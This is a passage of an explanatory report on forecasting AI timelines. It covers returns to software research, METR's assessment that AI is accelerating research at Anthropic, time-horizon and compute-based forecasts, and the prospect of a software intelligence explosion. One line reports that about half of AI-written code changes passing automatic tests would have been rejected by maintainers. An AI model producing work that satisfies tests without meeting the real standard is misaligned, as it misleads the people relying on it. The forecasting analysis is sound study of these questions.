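where L is research labor, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for research and development. Ten times the labor on the same chips speeds up progress about 3.5-fold.

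If we put this into the feedback loop with the chips fixed and only labor growing with S, dI/dt is proportional to I^(0.55r), and progress accelerates only if r is above about 1.8. But more efficient software can also reduce the number of operations an experiment needs. If doubling efficiency halves the operations every experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, so C in effect grows as fast as L and the threshold is 1 again. The real threshold should therefore be between 1 and 1.8, depending on what share of the useful experiments need fewer operations as software improves. The estimate of r for image recognition, 1.4, is within that range.

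The published estimates may also be too high for this purpose. They divide progress by the growth in the number of researchers, but the computing power those researchers used also grew, very probably faster. If progress depends on both, some of the progress the estimates attribute to researchers came from the increase in computing power.

Eth and Davidson expect automated AI researchers to need less compute for each discovery. They could remove bugs before an experiment starts, watch every run and stop it as soon as the result is clear, and compare each result with everything already known. They could also concentrate on research that needs little compute, such as improving prompts and the software around the model. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so small experiments can sometimes stand in for large ones. Eth and Davidson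 concede that once the best systems are far beyond today's, tests on models the size of GPT-3 may no longer be informative, and each useful experiment will need more compute.

Ho cites Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5 and has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Some ideas also work only at large scale. Training a model to reason at length would have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but it became one of the most important methods with much larger models. An AI researcher limited to small experiments would have discarded it. Ho thinks these limits are probably strong, though weaker for gains that come from better data, and gives about a 15% chance that software could improve 100,000-fold in a year.

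Academic economists have begun to study this question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from July 2026, models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain acceleration, according to *Notes*, a series of informal research updates from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Models of this feedback need an estimate of how much AI already contributes, and until late 2026 outsiders had almost no evidence on which to base one.

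### Inside Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the first detailed outside assessment of how much AI speeds up research at a leading developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment and spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, with a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

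The assessment concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

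The result depends on which models the analyst includes. With models from all developers, the acceleration is only 1.4-fold. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less specialized for benchmarks than its rivals' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump instead of a faster trend.

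METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so something else must explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

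Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help competitors. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing material, both of which anyone would need to calculate r. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The benchmark result would be worth taking seriously even without the redacted evidence, but outsiders cannot test the 80% judgment.

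METR and Anthropic also differ on how to classify recent progress. To meet the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated", capabilities must improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors that it may meet this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's figures as showing that it already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

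### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling the work of each researcher, as Cotra explains. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so if compute grows no faster than before, software has to provide all of the extra progress. If software used to provide 55% of progress on a logarithmic scale, as one earlier estimate suggests, its contribution has to rise from 0.55 to 1.55, or about 2.8-fold, to double the total. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5- to 3-fold, or 2- to 3-fold after allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

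The second step accounts for experiments. Cotra assumes that labor and computing for experiments matter equally, so software progress depends on the square root of each. If that computing grows no faster than usual, labor has to grow 4-fold to 9-fold, which is the square of 2 to 3.

Last, faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates, with much uncertainty, that the necessary increase after several months is perhaps 10-fold. Anthropic's employees informally report about 12-fold. A 10-fold increase here is like giving each researcher ten days of working time for every day that passes. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, because they would get in each other's way.

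A figure that high surprised people who follow the subject closely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from earlier in 2026, used the same definition and judged even a 4-fold increase very unlikely at the time. Employees' reports are also weak evidence, since people easily confuse doing more with achieving more. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR still infers from the eightfold increase that coding agents alone more than double what a researcher gets done. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If coding was a third of a researcher's work and output depends on each part in proportion to its share, then eight times as much equally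 good code multiplies total output by the cube root of 8, or 2.

Tadepalli thinks Cotra's second step goes wrong, because Anthropic would not have left its computing for experiments on the old path. Once AI makes researchers K times as productive, each chip that tests their ideas becomes more valuable, and a sensible company buys more of them. If it expands computing K-fold too, Greenblatt's formula gives

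K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

A 2.8-fold rise in software progress then requires researchers to be only 2.8 times as productive, rather than the 8 times that Cotra's squaring implies. AI would then directly contribute 55% of METR's 80%, or 44% of the total acceleration, and the chips would contribute the remaining 36%.

This depends on extra chips being available without a steep rise in cost. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, reports Tadepalli's own calculation that AI would get the full 80% if the cost of extra computing rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. Anthropic blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for a loss in the same period, so rising costs are plausible. But METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, so growth in computing for experiments may still have sped up.

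The dispute matters a good deal for a software intelligence explosion, where the number of chips is fixed by definition. Anthropic could respond to better AI researchers by giving them more chips. If much of its acceleration came from the extra chips, the same AI would have sped up progress less on fixed hardware. In that case, METR's finding of no bottleneck within a year may only mean that Anthropic expects to keep buying chips.

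### AI researchers on their own

AI is much less useful for research when nobody guides it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though employees saw "signs of life" and thought this could change soon. Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

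A company can still double its pace with AI that is not yet an independent researcher, because research consists of several kinds of work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide it into choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them and analyzing the results. Suppose, for illustration, that AI does nine-tenths of a researcher's work 100 times as fast and gives no help with the rest. The time needed falls to

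0.9/100 + 0.1 = 0.109

of what it was, so the researcher works about nine times as fast. That is close to Cotra's estimate of 10-fold, with AI contributing nothing at all to the last tenth. One of the researchers METR interviewed described much the same situation, in which only ideas and computing, and no longer code, hold the work back.

AI has improved fastest where a computer can score the result. Anthropic repeatedly gives its new models the task of speeding up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 an unreleased model reached about 52 times, according to Tom's Hardware. METR's measure of acceleration also consists of well-specified tasks, so it would fully capture this kind of gain but might miss slow progress elsewhere. Automatic tests can also overstate the quality of the work. METR found in March 2026 that software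 project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed them.

The feedback loop can run as the equations describe only if AI also does the last tenth of the work, because they assume that research effort grows in proportion to S. If a fixed number of people still have to do that tenth, research can never go more than ten times as fast, however efficient the software becomes. Progress then levels off at a higher speed instead of accelerating. Reassigning people can ease this limit for a while. Eth and Davidson point out that when AI handles 95% of the tasks, all the human researchers can move to the remaining 5%, which then get 20 times as much human attention as before.

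This limit may not last long. On Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier, so the gains extend beyond tasks that can be scored automatically. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Picking the better of two ideas is easier than coming up with a good one, but research requires both. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow, so anticipating the change will require better tests.

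## How do forecasters turn efficiency gains into dates?

Forecasters get a date by extending a trend until it reaches a threshold. Training efficiency is part of the trend, so faster efficiency gains make the date earlier. The threshold usually matters as much and rests on weaker evidence, because nobody has yet built the system being forecast. Most methods also forecast a more demanding milestone than AI that matches most people on analytic tasks.

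| Method | Event it dates | Compared with matching most people |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did | Higher |
| Takeoff models | AI that can do 20% and then 100% of cognitive tasks | Starts lower, ends higher |
| Time horizon | A chosen success rate on tasks of a chosen length | Depends on the length |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | A chosen score | Depends on the score |
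| AI Futures Model | AI that can replace a leading company's programmers, then its researchers | Higher |
| Surveys of AI researchers | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Higher |
| Metaculus questions | One system that passes a fixed list of tests | Fairly close |

### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published the best-known forecast based on training compute. She first asked how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative AI system with 2020 methods, and took six possible answers from biology. The smallest starts from the computing a brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, is an estimate of all the computing nervous systems did over the course of evolution.

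Three of the other answers assume a neural network that does about as much computing per second as a brain. They differ in how long the network must act before its performance can be judged, from seconds to years. The longer this takes, the more compute training needs. The last answer bases the number of parameters on the size of the genome. Cotra gave the three brain-sized networks a combined weight of 65%, the lifetime answer 5%, the genome and evolution answers 10% each, and the possibility that all six were too low the remaining 10%.

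Next she estimated how much compute a developer could buy each year. She assumed that the FLOP a dollar buys would double about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years until it approached 1% of a large country's GDP. She also assumed that the compute required would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved. The probability that a developer could afford transformative AI in a given year is the share of her distribution for required compute that falls below the amount the developer could buy. That probability passed 50% around 2050. Two years after making this estimate, she moved her median to about 2040.

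A simplified version shows how much the efficiency rate matters. Start with the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025, and let compute grow 1.9-fold a year, which is what Cotra's assumptions about prices and spending imply. If R is the requirement with the methods of 2025 and g is the yearly efficiency gain, the wait in years is

t = ln(R / (5 × 10²⁶)) / ln(1.9 × g)

The two requirements in the table are invented.

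| Yearly efficiency gain | Wait if R is 10³¹ FLOP | Wait if R is 10³⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold, close to Cotra's assumption | 11 years | 21 years |
| 3-fold | 6 years | 11 years |
| 10-fold | 3 years | 7 years |

Raising efficiency gains from 1.3-fold to 3-fold shortens the wait in the right-hand column by ten years, while raising them from 3-fold to 10-fold shortens it by only about four more. Compute has also grown faster than Cotra assumed. If compute for the largest training runs kept growing at its recent rate of 5-fold a year, with 3-fold efficiency gains, the waits would be about four and seven years.

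The efficiency rate also affects the starting point. Cotra stated her requirements for 2020 methods, so anyone using them today has to adjust for progress since then. Five years of progress reduce the requirement by a factor of about 4 at 1.3-fold a year, and by a factor of 243 at 3-fold a year. At the faster rate, that difference alone equals more than two years of progress.

The weakest assumption is that we can estimate the compute needed to train an AI from how much computation a brain does, even though the two processes are quite different. Cotra's distribution covers 17 orders of magnitude because biology doesn't narrow the answer much. The forecast also requires an estimate of how fast efficiency improves at the frontier, but most measured rates are for catching up to capabilities that already exist.

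### Adding AI's effect on research

Cotra's rate of efficiency gains stays the same however good AI becomes at research. Tom Davidson dropped that assumption in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. The report's model has two main inputs. The first is the effective compute needed for AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's best guess was about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods. The second is how many times more effective compute this takes than AI that can do 20% of those tasks, weighted by their economic value. Davidson guessed 10,000 times more.

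The model then repeats a loop. Effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do. AI does that share of hardware and software research, and the extra work makes chips and algorithms improve faster. Effective compute then grows faster, so AI can do a larger share of tasks in the next round. Gains in training efficiency therefore lead to more automation, which leads to further gains. How strongly training efficiency responds to research effort depends on r, the returns to software research.

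Without help from AI, a 10,000-fold gap would close in about 3.4 years if compute grew 5-fold and efficiency 3-fold a year. If AI doubled the pace of software progress throughout, efficiency would grow 9-fold a year and the gap would close in 2.4 years. Davidson's median for the period was about three years.

Nobody has measured the gap, and the result depends heavily on it. At the same growth rates and without the loop, a 100-fold gap closes in under two years and a millionfold gap in about five. The model also needs an assumption about how far extra work on automated tasks can make up for tasks that AI can't do yet. If the extra work makes up for very little, the last few human tasks slow down the whole process.

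Davidson's newer and much simpler model predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can sustain accelerating progress, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). That condition is disputed, and anyone who doubts it can learn very little from the one-year figure.

### How to measure a time horizon

Some forecasters extrapolate AI ability directly rather than from compute. They most often use the time horizon, a measure METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It rates models by how long skilled people take to do the tasks the models can complete.

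METR begins with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the result. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them, usually about four attempts per task. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each AI model then attempts each task six times. For each model, METR fits the curve

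ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is higher for more capable models, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). For an 80% success rate the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the horizon is shorter. If β were 0.6, for example, the 80% horizon would be a fifth of the 50% horizon.

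A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster. The model's chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on an early version of the test. It always succeeded on a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

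The human times are also for newcomers, such as freelancers who have never seen the project. Someone who knows the code well would often be much quicker, so an eight-hour horizon represents less work than an experienced employee does in a day.

### The readings and what they imply

The first six readings below use the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The Claude Opus 4.6 reading comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The GPT-6 Astra reading comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a news report on METR's November update. That update added much longer tasks, so the GPT-6 Astra reading is not strictly comparable with the others.

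| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
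| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | Not given |

The doubling time depends on where the trend begins. It is 196 days, or about six and a half months, when measured since 2019, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. It also depends on the choice of tasks, and the older collection gave 165 and 109 days for the same last two periods. According to Faisal, the November update put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

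To turn a doubling time into a date, forecasters count the doublings needed to reach a target horizon and multiply by the doubling time. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4, doublings. That is about 14 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months and 24 months if it doubles every 7. Starting from a 40-hour working week, a working month is 2.1 doublings away, or about 7 months at the November rate. A 2,000-hour working year is 5.6 doublings from the same starting point, which takes 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling and a little over three years at 7.

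Training efficiency doesn't appear in this calculation. The trend is measured over calendar time, so it combines the effects of better algorithms, more compute, new data and better software around the model. It will continue only if their combined effect continues. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, cites a finding that training compute historically grew 3- to 4-fold a year and that time horizons grew about as fast. Since 2024, horizons have grown about 10-fold a year, although compute growth did not speed up. The post attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, which started from such a small share of training compute that developers could scale it up very quickly.

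That would make the fast trend temporary, and the post's best guess was a return to 7-month doublings over 2026 and 2027. The November reading doesn't show this slowdown yet. But it may only be delayed, because compute for reinforcement learning can't keep growing faster than total compute once it makes up a large share of the total.

### Is a doubling always the same size?

An extrapolation from a week to a month assumes that doubling a task's length always adds about the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data for 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ t in the curve with a flexible function of it, f(log₂ t), which all the systems share:

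ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

For most task lengths, f is close to the straight line implied by the usual assumption, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did.

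Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But nobody knows the shape of f, which relates task length to difficulty, for tasks that take a month or a year. Another flat stretch would let horizons jump from weeks to months with little real progress, while a steep one would slow their growth for a long time.

The horizon measurements have become less reliable as models have improved. Version 1.1 of the task collection has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only 5 of them and estimated how long the others take. By February 2026, the best models failed few of the tasks in the collection, which METR (2026) described as nearly saturated in its monthly progress report. The results page now carries a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In a March note, METR (2026) explained that correcting a modelling mistake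 had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had affected older models less.

The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. That would move a forecast date by four months at the November rate and eight months at the 7-month rate.

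METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, a bias that remains untested. If it did, the measured times for those tasks are too short, the true horizons of recent models are longer than the published ones, and the true doubling time is shorter.

### From test tasks to jobs

METR's tasks are much tidier than ordinary work, with complete instructions and answers that a program can check. This is a more serious problem for anyone forecasting whole jobs. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

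For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues therefore added more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people, although the same generation of models could finish a week's worth of programming.

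In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use on their own research tasks. Extrapolating benchmark scores to September 2026 gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

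Part of that gap probably comes from the 80% standard. Researchers sometimes give an AI system tasks that nobody could do, or describe them badly. If a fifth of tasks fail for these reasons regardless of length, no system can reach 80% even on the shortest ones, and the horizon shrinks to almost nothing. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less, is far ahead of both companies. But such tasks would not obviously explain the slow growth. The comparison is good evidence that AI could reach a month-long horizon on METR's tasks well before it can do a month of ordinary work.

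AI can also have its predicted effects at shorter horizons than forecast. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that models would need horizons of about six months to double the pace of research inside AI companies. But METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was already close to a doubling, when horizons were nearer a week.

### Extrapolating the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers far more than programming, but its points have no natural meaning. The scale assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. That is a gain of 20 points in 14 months, or about 17 a year, and a forecaster can extend this rate to any future date. But no research has established which score corresponds to a median accountant or a whole job. Forecasters therefore often convert index scores into time horizons, as in the extrapolation that Naam criticizes,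 and their forecasts then have the weaknesses of both measures.

Better training efficiency raises the score a given amount of compute can produce, so it contributes to the slope of scores over time. Ho and colleagues assumed that ability rises with the logarithm of training compute. If so, scores should rise in a straight line when effective compute grows by the same factor each year, and an upward bend suggests that the factor is increasing.

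In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for such a bend. The researchers used four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. They fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. They fitted each curve to the early data only, measured its errors over the following six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. Testing a curve on data not used to fit it is fairer, because a flexible curve can always match past data.

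Three of the four measures had clearly accelerated. The best fit was two separate straight lines, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for models that don't. The reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a situation developers have not trained for much, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

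The acceleration is real, but Epoch AI can confirm it only in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The test also can't show which curve is right for a long forecast, because several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines. Their forecasts hardly differ over six months, but over five years the lines give steady improvement, while a hyperbola, one of these curves, may reach infinity.

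### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, combines most of these factors in one simulation. A leading AI company reaches the first milestone, the Automated Coder, when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Later milestones are the Superhuman AI Researcher, which meets the same standard against the best human researchers, and an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. All three set a higher bar than matching most people, although the first covers only programming.

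The model originally calculated the effective compute needed for the Automated Coder from the current doubling time of time horizons and a horizon the forecaster considered long enough. Suppose the 80% horizon is eight hours and doubles every four months, while effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Each doubling then takes about 2.5 times as much effective compute. If the Automated Coder requires a horizon of one working year, which is eight doublings away, it needs about 1,400 times today's effective compute.

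Because the requirement is stated in effective compute, the simulation can vary the pace of progress. As AI automates more of the coding and then more of the work of choosing experiments, efficiency improves faster, so the 1,400-fold increase arrives sooner than eight doublings would at the old rate. It arrives later if chips become scarce.

The required horizon is mostly a guess. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. The three also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5.

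The date depends even more on whether each doubling takes the same increase in effective compute as the last or a smaller one, and forecasters disagree about this. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, eight doublings take 23 months instead of 32. Even an unlimited number would take only 40 months, so changing the requirement from one year to ten would hardly change the date.

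### From task length to measured speed-up

These problems led the group to add a second way of setting the requirement in August 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that it relies on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the excess above 1. If U is the current uplift, U* is the uplift of an Automated Coder, and d is the doubling time of the excess, the wait is

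t = d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

The required uplift is easier to justify than a required horizon. It is 32 in the full model's median case, and raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months to the forecast. But current uplift is hard to measure, and the available estimates vary widely.

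| Current uplift | Basis | Wait with Kokotajlo's other medians |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Top of the range in a METR study | 33 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months |
| 4 | Average in a survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 13 months |

METR thinks its study gave too low a figure, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part and risk working without it. The staff survey probably gave too high a figure, but a constant exaggeration would not distort the growth rate much. The survey average rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, that means the excess over 1 doubled every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the newest model in the survey was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to 5 months in deference to other researchers.

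They also built a version that extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and all three versions gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. They call this somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more encouraging if the versions were independent, but all three project the growth of the same few companies' coding products during roughly the same two years. If that growth slowed, all three dates would be wrong.

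The August update also corrected how efficiency gains take effect. Earlier versions applied each improvement immediately, but a company has to train a new model to benefit from most discoveries. The simulation now includes the leading model's training run, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

### When the evidence surprises the model

In November, METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, with AI behind perhaps 80% of the change. Lifland and colleagues put AI's contribution at about 1.7-fold, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). Even their most aggressive forecast from the simulation in August had given a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up that large by November.

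The simulation produces many histories, each with different settings. The forecasters responded by keeping only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Half of these reached the Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the date by which half had done so moved later, because histories that meet both conditions have slower growth than those selected on the November speed-up alone.

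Filtering is a standard way to learn from evidence, but it works badly when the model is wrong. If fewer than 4% of the histories fit the evidence, those that remain have unusual settings, which determine all the later projections. Lifland and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for the model's failure but reach no firm conclusion. They also give considerable weight to simpler extrapolations. One extends a straight line through "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, and another extends the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation. The simpler methods mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

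Nearly all of these calculations depend on how much AI is speeding up research at a single company. METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, as Mowshowitz also reports. If it were 1.3-fold, the August forecasts would need little revision. The dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

### Surveys of researchers

Forecasters can survey experts instead of building a model, but the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In the largest survey, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI conferences. In one question, it asked them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In a similar survey a year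 earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

Other respondents estimated when machines could fully automate every occupation, and their 50% date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should be able to automate every occupation soon afterwards. The 69-year gap between the task and occupation dates suggests that many researchers did not have a consistent forecast in mind. Both thresholds are also very high. A system could do almost every analytic task better than most people and still meet neither, since the tasks include physical ones and the machine has to do all of them better and more cheaply.

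These forecasts reflect training efficiency only through what the respondents know about it. The Forecasting Research Institute and METR included it explicitly in a small pilot, which METR described in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* in August 2025. They asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration.

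The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When asked to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts hardly moved, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters rose to 18%. That result would have removed most of the disagreement between the two groups. Supposing that AI beat people on day-long research tasks made little difference, because many respondents already expected it.

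These medians are fragile because they come from only 18 participants, and METR notes that answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The medians also predate the evidence from Anthropic. The pilot is more useful for showing which results would change people's minds than for its probabilities.

### Forecasting platforms and markets

Metaculus lets anyone forecast a question and combines the answers, giving more weight to recent ones. Its questions use lists of tests instead of vague ideas such as "human-level" so that someone can later judge whether the event has happened. The question on "weakly general" AI requires a single system that can pass a Turing test, answer questions about ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn an old video game within 100 hours of play. These are short tasks at roughly the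 level of an ordinary or somewhat above-average adult, so this question comes closer to "matching most people" than any other forecast described here.

A second Metaculus question, about the first "general AI system", requires the system to pass a longer adversarial Turing test, answer harder exam questions, solve difficult programming problems and assemble a complicated model car from its parts. During 2025 the community's median date was in the early 2030s. Because assembling the car is a physical task, that date partly depends on progress in robotics and may be too late as an estimate for analytic work.

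Prediction markets have the same problem with definitions, and they are also more informative about the next year or two than about distant events. Traders who are right about an event in 2035 have to wait until 2035 for their money, which could earn interest elsewhere, so they have little reason to correct a wrong price. Some AI markets pay out when a company announces that it has built artificial general intelligence, so their prices partly reflect what the company will choose to announce.

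## Why do forecasters disagree, and whose forecasts have held up?

Forecasters disagree mainly about what will happen once AI can do AI research by itself. Those who expect a software intelligence explosion mostly predict AI that outperforms experts in every field by 2030, while those who doubt it mostly give dates in the mid-2030s or later. Nearly all of these forecasts concern the whole-job bar or something higher, because AI has already passed the median-adult bar on short tasks. Over the past two years, people who expected fast progress have usually predicted test scores and revenue more accurately, but most of their long-range dates are still in the future.

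### Forecasts for the next few years

Several forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster at the AI Futures Project, had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would exist before 2029. On November 10, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now thought one would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They estimated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario, and that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive by the end of 2027 even if progress got no faster.

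Cotra had made a related argument four days earlier. If AI lets researchers do a year's work in a month, and better AI then speeds them up further, extending the trend implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive, but thinks METR's findings point to much earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected.

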